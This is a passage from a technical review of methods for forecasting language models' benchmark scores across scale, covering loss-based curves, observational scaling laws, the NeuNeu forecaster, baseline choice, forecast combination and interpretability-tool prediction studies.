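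The threshold of 2.2 depends on the text and tokenizer Du and colleagues used, so it can't be applied to another model family. A threshold also causes the same difficulty for a two-step fit as for a direct one. None of the 28 models that Du and colleagues trained on at most 500 billion tokens scored clearly above chance on the four hard sets. Their losses differed, but their scores were flat, so a forecaster could not use them to fit the second curve. Van Adrichem and colleagues got around this problem on GSM8K by using hints. A forecaster with enough compute could also train a small model for longer and see where the curve bends, since Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold after training on up to 3 trillion tokens.

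### When the correspondence holds

Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed, and later work found that this condition is essential. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to tests. They fitted a shifted power law,

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

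and checked whether each change to the training moved models onto a different curve. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference. The tokenizer and the architecture made little, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which works quite differently. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot.

Training data had a large effect in the side-by-side comparisons. A Mamba model trained on C4 and another trained on educational web pages had almost the same average loss on general text, 3.61 and 3.63, but their average losses on test answers were 4.75 and 3.88. A Llama model trained on C4 had losses of 3.58 on general text and 4.78 on test answers, very close to those of the Mamba model trained on the same data.

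Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted curves relating one loss to another, which is easier than predicting scores. Their Mamba model followed the curve on ARC-Challenge even though it never scored above chance there. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured accuracy and found that models of different sizes, trained with several strategies for expanding a limited dataset, fell on a single curve of accuracy against loss. But that accuracy is an average over five tasks, which can hide irregularities in any one of them.

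A lower training loss does not always mean better task performance, even when models train on the same text. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a wide model of 64 layers with a narrower one of 256 layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. A curve fitted through loss would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order, and a researcher with a good hypothesis about depth could make a better forecast.

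Models with equal loss can also perform differently after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small, and then trained the resulting models further on reasoning problems. Models with lower loss before this extra training were usually more accurate after it. In some groups, though, the models with lower loss ended up less accurate, and models with similar losses ended up with different accuracies. Developers train nearly every released chatbot further, so loss at the end of initial training predicts the chatbot's performance less well than the raw model's.

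### Eighteen tasks out of 46

The strongest case against forecasting from loss comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They went back to the data of an influential 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had found that average error over many tasks falls predictably with loss, and looked at its 46 tasks one at a time. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly, in the sense that scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular scaling:

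- *Inverse*: the score gets worse as loss improves.
- *Nonmonotonic*: the score changes direction along the way.
- *Noisy*: there is a trend, but the scores scatter widely around it.
- *Trendless*: the score has no clear relation to loss.
- *Breakthrough*: the score is flat and then rises steeply.

The 39% figure somewhat understates how well two-step fits work, because it counts only tasks that follow a straight line. A sigmoid describes the breakthrough tasks well, and it can forecast them if some of the small models are already past the bend. It can't describe a score that falls and then recovers. Mechanistic forecasts could improve most on extrapolation for tasks like that, since someone who knew why larger models were getting worse might also know when the decline would stop.

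Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on C4 and on RedPajama, another large text collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups lay on the same curve when loss was measured on C4 and on different curves when it was measured on code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code, so models trained on it predict code well but are no better at everyday English.

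Even the kind of irregularity depended on the setup. Ten of the tasks also appear in *DataDecide* (2025), a set of models trained on 25 different datasets. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the data of Gadre and colleagues but scaled cleanly in *DataDecide*, though the two versions of the test offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a visible trend only in the older data, because the *DataDecide* models covered too narrow a range of losses.

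### Better measurement

Lourie, Hu and Cho describe scaling laws for tasks as unreliable under current practice, but they don't regard the failures as permanent. They compare the situation with the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. Better ways of measuring and fitting may remove some of the irregularity. Bad measurement affected their own data, and they had to leave out Social IQa because the testing software had wrong answer keys for it.

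Lourie and colleagues followed this up in *Small-Scale Experiments* and found that poor tuning hides the first curve, from size and data to loss, in very small models. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each scale. It appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Gradually reducing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also cut the squared error of the extrapolated loss by 98%. They still warn that extrapolating from small models compounds small errors. The study improves the first step but does not test the second, from loss to ability, because it assumes that models trained on the same text have equal ability if they have equal loss.

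Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, worked on the second step. They put the losses on many texts into the sigmoid at once, each with its own fitted weight, so they didn't have to choose a single validation text. Their predictions were accurate on 14 benchmarks, but an accurate fit needed more than 200 separate texts. With that many weights, a forecaster who has only a handful of checkpoints could fit almost anything.

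### A neural network in place of the curve

Instead of choosing a curve, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast how a language model's scores will develop. They thought average loss discards useful information, since two models can have the same average while one is good at common words and the other at rare ones.

NeuNeu takes as input the probabilities that the language model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, along with the model's scores so far on the task and the amount of training between them. A first set of layers compresses the probabilities into a short summary. A small transformer then combines this summary with the scores and predicts the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the score at a chosen later point. The 50th percentile is the forecast, and the others express its uncertainty.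 The network has 19.5 million parameters and runs in seconds on a laptop.

Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs from *DataDecide*, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run covered 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 score histories. They then tested it on new runs, including models of up to 12 billion parameters and one that isn't a pure transformer. NeuNeu was given the first 20% of each run and forecast the rest.

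NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, the same kind of sigmoid as in the second step above. The logistic curves were even given the true loss at every later point, so they made no errors in the first step. Their error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. NeuNeu also beat logistic curves on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its training, although the curves were fitted to those tasks. Its interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6% of the outcomes, close to the intended 80%. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

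The logistic curves were given the true loss, but only NeuNeu was given early scores from the run being forecast, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of NeuNeu on the score history alone, with no loss information, and it achieved about 90% of the improvement. The token probabilities supplied the remaining 10%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving a flexible model the run's early scores. A strict scale split would remove those scores, NeuNeu's most useful input, and Hu and colleagues did not test NeuNeu that way.

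Still, NeuNeu sets a higher standard for anyone who forecasts the end of a training run from its start. It works as a trend baseline even though its formula is implicit in millions of parameters. Forecasts from a mechanistic hypothesis that missed by an average of 2.5 points over the same runs would comfortably beat the logistic curves but lose to a network that had only learned regularities from old training runs.

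Losing to NeuNeu wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because a network trained on thousands of score histories may have learned the effects of the same mechanism without anyone having described it. The hypothesis may also apply to cases unlike the network's training data, such as a new kind of task. Hu and colleagues have so far tested NeuNeu only on multiple-choice tasks, and they note that free-form tasks may scale differently. They also suggest studying which patterns in the probabilities and score histories the network uses, since this could lead to better formulas.

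## Curves fitted across model families

A *model family* is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains by the same recipe. Most public families have only three to five sizes, too few to fit an S-shaped curve reliably. Hundreds of public models exist across all families, but plotting their scores against compute mixes efficient recipes with wasteful ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pool models from different families by using each model's scores on standard tests to forecast its score on another test. They call this fit an *observational scaling law* because it uses observations of existing models and needs no new training runs.

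### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Ruan and colleagues collected 77 base models (models without the further training that produces a chatbot) from 21 families. The eight tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (truthfulness), XWinograd (pronoun puzzles in several languages) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

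A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a few numbers can stand in for all eight scores. Principal component analysis finds those numbers. The first *principal component* is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. For each model,

S_k = Σᵢ γ_kᵢ · (Bᵢ − mean Bᵢ)

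where Bᵢ is the model's score on test i and γ_kᵢ is the weight of that test in component k. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is roughly an overall average, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

Within a family, each component should follow a straight line in log compute:

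S_k ≈ θ_k · log C + ν_k

The numbers θ_k and ν_k differ between families and measure how efficiently each family's recipe turns compute into capability. The lines fit well for the first component, with an R² above 0.9 in the families that Ruan and colleagues checked. The other two components are less regular. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, log compute explains only 8% of the variation in the second component and 4% in the third. The second component rises with compute in Pythia, an open research family, but falls in Meta's Llama-2.

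A sigmoid then turns the three components into the target score Q:

Q ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

The β's and α are the same for every family. The method depends on this assumption, which implies that two models with equal components should get the same target score regardless of who trained them or how much compute they took. The fit also allows a floor of up to 20%, though it is zero in most fits. Substituting the straight lines into the sigmoid gives the direct sigmoid in log compute, with a separate slope and position for each family. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, think this leaves too many coefficients to estimate, so they fit a model with one slope for all families and a different starting level for each. Their model also gives prediction intervals.

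Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas, so anyone can apply them. The one for two-digit multiplication, written in terms of the original scores as fractions, is

log-odds = 1.62·MMLU + 1.95·ARC-Challenge + 0.55·HellaSwag − 0.63·Winogrande + 0.14·TruthfulQA + 6.80·XWinograd + 6.52·HumanEval − 8.00

BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 3.9 × 10²³ operations to train, while the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, took 8.4 × 10²². From their published test scores, the formula forecasts 33% for BLOOM and 43% for the Llama-2 model, whereas any curve that rises with compute would forecast a higher value for BLOOM.

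The same formula can express BLOOM's capability as an amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues fit a line from log compute to the log-odds for the Llama-2 models, then use it to estimate how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match another model. Matching BLOOM would take about 4.9 × 10²² operations, an eighth of what BLOOM actually used. This conversion lets them plot all 77 models on one horizontal axis, but it does not change the forecasts.

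### Forty-seven models to fit, thirty to forecast

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues split the models at 8.4 × 10²² operations, the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. This left 47 models for fitting and 30 larger ones for testing. They computed the component weights from the 47 alone.

They tried the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The table gives the root mean squared error on the held-out models, in points, for a sigmoid in compute fitted to all families at once and for sigmoids in one and three components.

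| Task | Compute only | One component | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 |

Three components predicted performance better than compute did on every task, by a factor of two or more. This is impressive because these abilities were supposed to be unpredictable from small models, most of which scored poorly on the tasks.

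However, the comparison favors the method because the compute curve is a weak baseline. It treats operations as equally useful in every family, which is badly wrong for BLOOM. A curve for a single family would be fairer where the family has enough sizes. Ruan and colleagues tried this with Qwen1.5 on the two language tasks and with OPT, another of Meta's families, on the two arithmetic tasks. Each family's curve extrapolated accurately on one task and failed on the other.

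Accuracy also depends heavily on the number of components. Using one component gives worse predictions than using compute on two of the four tasks, and its error of 60 points on subtraction makes it useless there. Adding a fourth component raises the subtraction error from 13 points to 22. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because three gave the best results in most of their experiments, so the held-out models had some influence on the method.

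Their forecasts for later models avoid this problem. When they released the paper in May 2024, they included the fitted formulas and committed to testing them, without refitting, on future models. By September they had collected 20 more models from eight families, including a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. The method held up well, at least over those four months. With the new models added to the test set, the three-component errors were 6, 6, 11 and 10 points, in the order of the table, compared with 11, 14, 25 and 35 for compute.

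These forecasts were registered only in the sense that their formulas were fixed in advance. The forecast for each new model depended on that model's scores on the input tests, so nobody could have calculated it in May.

### Where to cut and what to leave out

Ruan and colleagues made the arithmetic tasks harder to forecast in two ways. They lowered the cut-off for these tasks to a quarter of its original value, to about 2.1 × 10²² operations. With the original cut-off, the forecast was trivial because many of the small models could already do the arithmetic almost perfectly. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs, since a model that can solve word problems can presumably add and subtract.

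Both choices are sensible, but the first changed which method was more accurate on subtraction. At the original cut-off, the compute curve missed by about 5 points on that task and the component forecast by about 18. At the lower cut-off, the compute curve missed by 27 points and the component forecast by 13. A curve fitted to compute predicts well once the small models have reached the top of the S-curve, because the rest of the curve is flat.

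Ruan and colleagues also varied the cut-off, holding out between 5% and 60% of the models, and averaged the squared errors. They did this for all four tasks, splitting the models once by compute and once by score. The components had a lower average error than compute in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the Persian questions with the models split by compute, where compute had less than half the components' average error.

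Removing GSM8K illustrates a more general problem with choosing input tests. If one of them closely resembles the target, the forecast will be accurate but will provide little evidence about whether more general abilities predict the target. The forecast will be less accurate if the tests don't measure an ability the target requires. On a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the three-component forecast missed by about 31 points and the compute forecast by 65. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their tests did not cover what this task requires. A researcher who knew which abilities it requires might forecast it much better.

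The method takes little compute by the standards of scaling research, because the forecaster only has to run the target test on existing models. For forecasts on GSM8K, 12 well-chosen models worked about as well as all 47, while even 16 models picked at random gave much worse forecasts.

### One score from other scores

The compute curve needs only the held-out model's training compute. The observational law, as Ruan and colleagues tested it, needs the model's scores on seven or eight other tests, so someone must already have trained the model and run most of the standard evaluations on it. Ruan and colleagues revised their paper in July 2024 to clarify that its forecasts start from test scores rather than compute.

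In the running example, suppose that a single component describes the three small models well, with values of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.6, so the fourth model, with a hundred times the compute of the third, should reach 3.4. A sigmoid fitted to the three models' scores then forecasts 64%. The direct sigmoid gave the same forecast, because within one family the component is just log compute rescaled. If the fourth model already exists and its scores on the other tests put its component at 3.1, the forecast falls to 56%. Pooling families can improve the sigmoid, but this correction comes entirely from testing the fourth model.

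The need for other scores is sometimes an advantage, because forecasters can use published test scores when a model's training compute is secret and a compute curve can't be used. Ruan and colleagues used the results of weaker models to forecast how well two such models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, would do on AgentBench, a set of tasks that require many steps of action. The typical error was 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, a similar benchmark, the forecast for GPT-4 was off by 6 points.

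In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' scores on other benchmarks predict their score on a given one. They took 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and sorted the models into four groups by release date. They fitted sigmoids to the oldest group to forecast the second, then to the two oldest to forecast the third, and so on. For each benchmark they forecast, they computed the principal component from the other five.

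Predictions from a new model's first component had a typical error of 0.068, or 6.8 points. The error was 0.102 with log compute and 0.146 with release date alone. It was 0.080 with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' answers. One component alone predicted better than compute here, unlike on two of Ruan and colleagues' tasks, perhaps because broad benchmarks depend more on general ability than three-digit subtraction does.

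Pimpale and colleagues then tested forecasts that don't use the new model's scores. They predicted the component from compute, then the benchmark score from the predicted component. The error was 0.105, compared with 0.119 for a curve that predicts the score directly from compute. Most of the component method's advantage over the direct curve had disappeared, which suggests that the advantage came from using the new model's own scores rather than from predicting through a component. Predicting through Elo ratings gave an error of 0.197, much worse than the direct curve.

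The two sets of errors are not strictly comparable, because the second covers only models on the *frontier*, meaning those that no model with less compute (or an earlier release date) outscored. Few models qualify, so the second set's errors are noisy, and a forecaster could not know in advance which new models would qualify.

Release date was a better input than compute in this second test. Predicting the component from the date, and then the benchmark from the component, gave an error of 0.082, the lowest of the six routes. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better recipes as well as more compute. They add that a forecast from one existing family's compute line would be too low for future families with better recipes.

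### Abilities or summaries

Names such as "reasoning" and "programming" suggest that the components measure real abilities. If they do, an observational scaling law is close to a mechanistic hypothesis that certain abilities produce the target behaviour. Ruan and colleagues sometimes read it this way. They found that HumanEval had a large weight in the formulas for both agent benchmarks and concluded that programming ability drives agent performance.

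Other weights make this reading doubtful. GSM8K has a weight of −0.42 in the formula for AgentBench but 2.28 in the formula for AgentBoard. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far is 34.27, on XWinograd, which tests whether models can work out what pronouns refer to in several languages. That skill is unlikely to be how models learn to subtract. A more likely explanation is that the input scores are so strongly correlated that weight can shift from one test to another with little effect on the forecasts. The formula can then predict well even if its individual weights mean very little.

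Kearns (2025) makes a more systematic objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that principal components lack *construct validity*, meaning that they don't capture what they are supposed to measure. Kearns argues that models differ so much in size that the first component may be little more than a proxy for size. He also argues that principal component analysis doesn't account for measurement error, so the effects of confusing instructions or wrong answer keys on test scores end up in the components as if they were ability.

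Kearns examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The first component again dominated, accounting for at least 73% of the variation. As an alternative, Kearns built a *structured capabilities model*, based on the factor models that psychologists use to study human abilities. In it, a model's parameter count influences several hidden abilities, which determine its scores together with a separate error for each task. No single ability dominated in this model, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variation that the tasks share.

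The evidence that the dominant component is only size is weaker than this suggests. Kearns also fitted a version without parameter count, and its three largest factors accounted for almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). A simpler factor model that used straight lines had a single dominant factor with 72%, so the switch to S-curves, rather than the addition of size, seems to have split that factor. Parameter count explained less than half the variation in that dominant factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

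The forecasts also suggest that the principal components are more than a stand-in for parameter count. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted the held-out task on the lowest 80% of its scores and forecast the top 20%. On a rescaled log-odds scale, the mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the principal components and 3.561 for parameter count alone.

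The difference between the structured model and the components is not statistically significant. About 70% of the difference comes from one task, which asks when a person could have visited a place given the rest of their day. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks and worse on the other seven. Kearns therefore gives good reasons not to treat the components as abilities, but little reason to expect a baseline built from them to forecast badly.

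Suppose a researcher claims that subtraction depends on a specific circuit for borrowing digits, and finds a large model that scores well on all the standard tests but lacks that circuit. An observational law, which predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on other tests, would forecast a high score on subtraction, while the researcher would forecast a low one. The law's forecast would not reflect the missing circuit unless one of its input tests depended on that circuit.

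## Choosing the baseline and matching its information

A researcher who checks for a borrowing circuit uses information from inside the large model, which is not an input to an observational law. If the researcher's forecast is more accurate, the reason may be the hypothesis or just the extra information. To tell which, the person running the comparison has to control what information each forecast can use.

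### What each forecaster may see

Apart from the held-out score, which nobody may see, the forecasts described so far use quite different information.

| Forecaster | Small models' scores | Large model's compute | Its loss | Its other scores | Its internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve in compute | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Two-step fit | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Second curve with measured loss | yes | no | yes | no | no |
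| Observational law | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Mechanistic forecast before training | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Mechanistic forecast after training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A network's internals are its parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anyone who can inspect them can also test the model, so the last row has a yes in every column.

The same forecast can beat one baseline and lose to another. In the running example, the direct sigmoid predicted 64% from compute alone, and the observational law predicted 56% when given the fourth model's other scores. Suppose the model scores 57% and a researcher with a mechanistic hypothesis had forecast 60%. The researcher missed by 3 points, the sigmoid by 7 and the law by 1.

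As with measured loss, the fair baseline depends on when the researcher made the forecast. The law uses the other test results, so losing to it means little if those results didn't exist yet. Beating the sigmoid also means little if the researcher had already read them, because they were disappointing and anyone who saw them would have predicted less than 64%.

Real comparisons have the same problem. Pimpale and colleagues' component method lost most of its lead over a compute curve when it could not use the new model's own scores. Hu and colleagues' NeuNeu got most of its advantage from the early scores of the run it was forecasting.

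Forecasters can also differ in what they know about the small models. The hinted fits of van Adrichem and colleagues use more tests of the small models but no extra information about the large one. A mechanistic forecaster usually also knows the small models' internals, which an ordinary trend curve doesn't use. But a person can extrapolate a trend in internals without any hypothesis. For example, they could measure how sharply attention heads focus in five small models, plot that against size and read off the value for a sixth. This is also a trend baseline, and a researcher who used the same measurements should have to beat it.

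The mechanistic forecast and the baseline should also be matched on effort. Chan suggests that a regulator could describe the tests only in general terms, withhold some of the initial results, or cap the forecaster's time and compute, as long as good forecasts of well-understood models remain possible. In forecasts across scale, these limits should apply to both the mechanistic forecaster and the person fitting the curve. If a researcher uses 10²¹ operations on experiments with small models, the person fitting the curve should get 10²¹ operations to train more of them.

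### Beating the strongest baseline available

The most demanding standard requires a mechanistic forecast to beat the best trend baseline anyone can build, whatever information that baseline uses. This standard suits a regulator who needs an accurate forecast and doesn't care which method produces it.

It also guards against weak baselines, which are common in other fields. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed machine learning solved equations of fluid flow and similar problems faster or better than standard methods. Sixty used a weak baseline, such as an inefficient solver or one running at needlessly high accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines, and the standard method outperformed machine learning in seven.

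Weather forecasters have argued about baselines for decades because they report accuracy as a *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error. The researcher's 3-point error gives a skill score of 0.88 against repeating the last small model's score, 0.57 against the sigmoid and −2 against the observational law. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that a weighted average of the long-run average and the current conditions is a more accurate naive forecast than either alone, so using this weighted average as the baseline lowers everyone's skill scores. By then, researchers had known this for about thirty years, but few had changed their baselines.

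Forecasts of the 1997–98 El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, show how much the choice of baseline matters. *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme* (Knaff and Landsea, 1997) describes a statistical baseline built from past averages, current conditions and recent trends, which deliberately leaves out physics. *How much skill was there in forecasting* (Landsea and Knaff, 2000) compared it with twelve other models, several of which simulated the ocean and atmosphere. Most of the twelve beat the assumption that current conditions would persist, but none beat the statistical baseline over the whole event at lead times of up to eight months.

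This result is also the best argument against using the standard to test understanding, since nobody took it as evidence that the ocean doesn't obey physics. Landsea and Knaff note that a more complex model has many more sources of error. For the same reason, a true hypothesis about a language model could produce less accurate forecasts than an extrapolated trend.

In practice, people often learn which baseline was strongest only after they see the result. In the running example, four of the direct fits gave 51%, 55%, 64% and 74%. Any score from 46% to 79% would be within 5 points of at least one of them, so a researcher who has to beat the closest curve is competing with the best of four guesses.

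### Beating a baseline with the same information

The comparison comes closer to testing the hypothesis if the researcher has to beat the strongest baseline given the same information, because an advantage in accuracy then can't come from having seen more data.

But it is hard to say what a person knows. A researcher who has followed the field for years has a rough idea of how scores on school mathematics tend to rise, and a curve fitted to three models doesn't include that knowledge. This is one reason to prefer Chan's control group of people to a curve alone.

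Matching can also go too far. Suppose a researcher works out that performance on a task depends on the number of layers, and uses the large model's published layer count to make a good forecast. If the person building the baseline then adds layer count as an input to match the information, the baseline uses the researcher's hypothesis. Both people should have access to the same data, but the researcher shouldn't have to tell the person building the baseline which part of it matters.

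### Improving the baseline by combining

A forecast can be less accurate than the baseline and still contain something the baseline lacks. The third standard therefore asks whether adding the mechanistic forecast to the baseline reduces the baseline's error. Suppose the two forecasts make these errors, in points, on five tasks:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +6 | +6 | −6 | −6 | +6 |
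| Mechanistic forecast | −8 | −8 | +8 | +8 | −8 |
| Average of the two | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The mechanistic forecast loses on every task, so it fails both of the other standards. Yet the average of the two forecasts misses by only 1 point. An identity in *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) explains why. For two forecasts with equal weights and errors e₁ and e₂, it becomes

((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − ((e₁ − e₂)/2)²

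On each task, the average squared error of the two forecasts is (36 + 64)/2 = 50. The forecasts are 14 points apart, and the square of half that gap is 49. Subtracting 49 from 50 gives a squared error of 1 for the average of the two forecasts.

The last term is never negative, so an average of forecasts always does at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. Neither forecast deserves credit for that guaranteed result, so the test is whether the average beats the baseline alone. If the mechanistic errors had been the same size but with the opposite signs, both forecasts would have been too high or too low together. The average would then have missed by 7 points, and the baseline alone would have done better.

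In the example, the mechanistic forecast carries information about the direction of the baseline's errors. Someone without it could toss a coin to decide whether to forecast 14 points above or below the baseline. The chance of picking the right direction on all five tasks is 1 in 32, and every wrong pick would leave the average 13 points off. Five tasks are too few to rule out luck, but the pattern would be hard to attribute to luck if it held over twenty.

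Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, observe that errors on opposite sides of the truth are rare, because most forecasters use similar methods and overlapping information. Averaging can help even when the errors aren't always opposite. Suppose neither forecast is biased, and the root mean square error is 6 points for the baseline and 8 for the mechanistic forecast. The average then has an error of 5 points if the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated and 6.1 if their correlation is 0.5. In the second case, giving the mechanistic forecast a weight of 23% would reduce the error to 5.8, but nobody can estimate that weight from a handful of tasks. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages are hard to beat in practice, partly because they need no estimated weights.

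With dozens of tasks, a statistical test can assess whether one forecast *encompasses* another, meaning that the best weighted average of the two is no more accurate than the first alone. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) traces this principle to econometric work of the 1980s. For yes-or-no outcomes, *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) fits recessions to the log-odds of two competing forecasts at once. In a comparison across scale, a coefficient of zero on the mechanistic forecast would mean that it adds nothing to the trend extrapolation.

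The weakness of this standard is that adding any different forecast, even another curve, might improve the baseline. In the running example, the log-linear fit gave 51% and the direct sigmoid gave 64%. Their average, 57.5%, is half a point from the assumed score of 57%, though neither curve uses a mechanism. So the baseline should already be a good combination of curves, as Murphy recommended for weather forecasting, before the mechanistic forecast is added.

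In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose among methods instead of averaging them. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into features that people can often label. The team took five standard methods for detecting a concept in activations, such as whether a headline made the front page, and added probes (simple classifiers) built on these features. For each of 113 datasets, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on new data. They picked the new probes on 14 datasets, but adding the probes slightly lowered average performance. The features had also seemed promising for tasks such as finding mislabelled data, until better baselines achieved the same results.

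### The same predictor with and without tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that accurately predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is arguably impossible without understanding its internals. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether tools for reading a model's internals help with such predictions. The study looked at prompt edits rather than changes of scale, but it did unusually well at matching the information available to the methods it compared.

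The CHIVE system finds surprising behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompts to learn what causes it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. It made the mistake in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min".

The predictor was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In other runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The three tools were one that answers questions about the activations, one that describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder. The predictor could not alter the prompt or the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment.

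None of the tools improved the predictions, which Karvonen and colleagues scored by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one (0.5 is guessing). On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. When the number of calls or the amount of text each covered was changed, the difference between scores with and without tools stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the tool that describes activations in words, so extra information can make predictions worse.

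They also ran a form of combination test on a subset of the claims, counting how often the verbal descriptions supported the proposed cause. These counts alone had an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation changed its AUROC by only 0.001, so most of the tool's information was already in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues have several reservations. Anyone with access to the target model could just run the edited prompt, so the test stands in for harder cases where no such check exists. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models deliberately trained to hide an odd behaviour. All three tools read only activations, but the cause may be recoverable only from the parameters or circuits. In a post, they add that most of their behaviours were fairly simple, and that developers often use these tools to ask what a model believed rather than what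 would have changed its answer. They still consider the tools valuable but would treat causal claims based on them as suggestive.

Their design would transfer easily to forecasts across scale. The same predictor could forecast a large model's score from the small models' scores, once with a mechanistic analysis of the small models and once without. A language model would suit this better than a person because it can make the second forecast with no memory of the analysis. Its training data would have to exclude the large model's results.

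### Tasks on which the forecasts disagree

A test can reliably show which of two forecasts is better only if they differ by more than the noise in the measured score. On a 500-question test, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the forecasts are 3 points apart and one exactly matches the model's underlying accuracy, the measured score will land closer to the wrong forecast about a quarter of the time. If they are 10 points apart, as in the earlier example of a model that grew wider but no deeper, this will happen about 1% of the time.

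Vision researchers choose tests this way. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes comparing models of human vision on images that the models classify differently, so that at least one must be wrong. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applies the idea to judgements of how alike two faces look. On faces designed to make six networks disagree, one network matched people's judgements significantly better than the other five, and a second set of such faces gave the same result.

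Researchers could use both the mechanistic hypothesis and a straight-line trend to forecast performance across model scale for every task on a long list, then keep only the tasks where the two forecasts differ by at least 10 points. The results would compare the two forecasts on those tasks, but would not measure how accurate either is in general. The mechanistic forecast could be more accurate on every selected task and still be less accurate than the straight line on the rest of the list.

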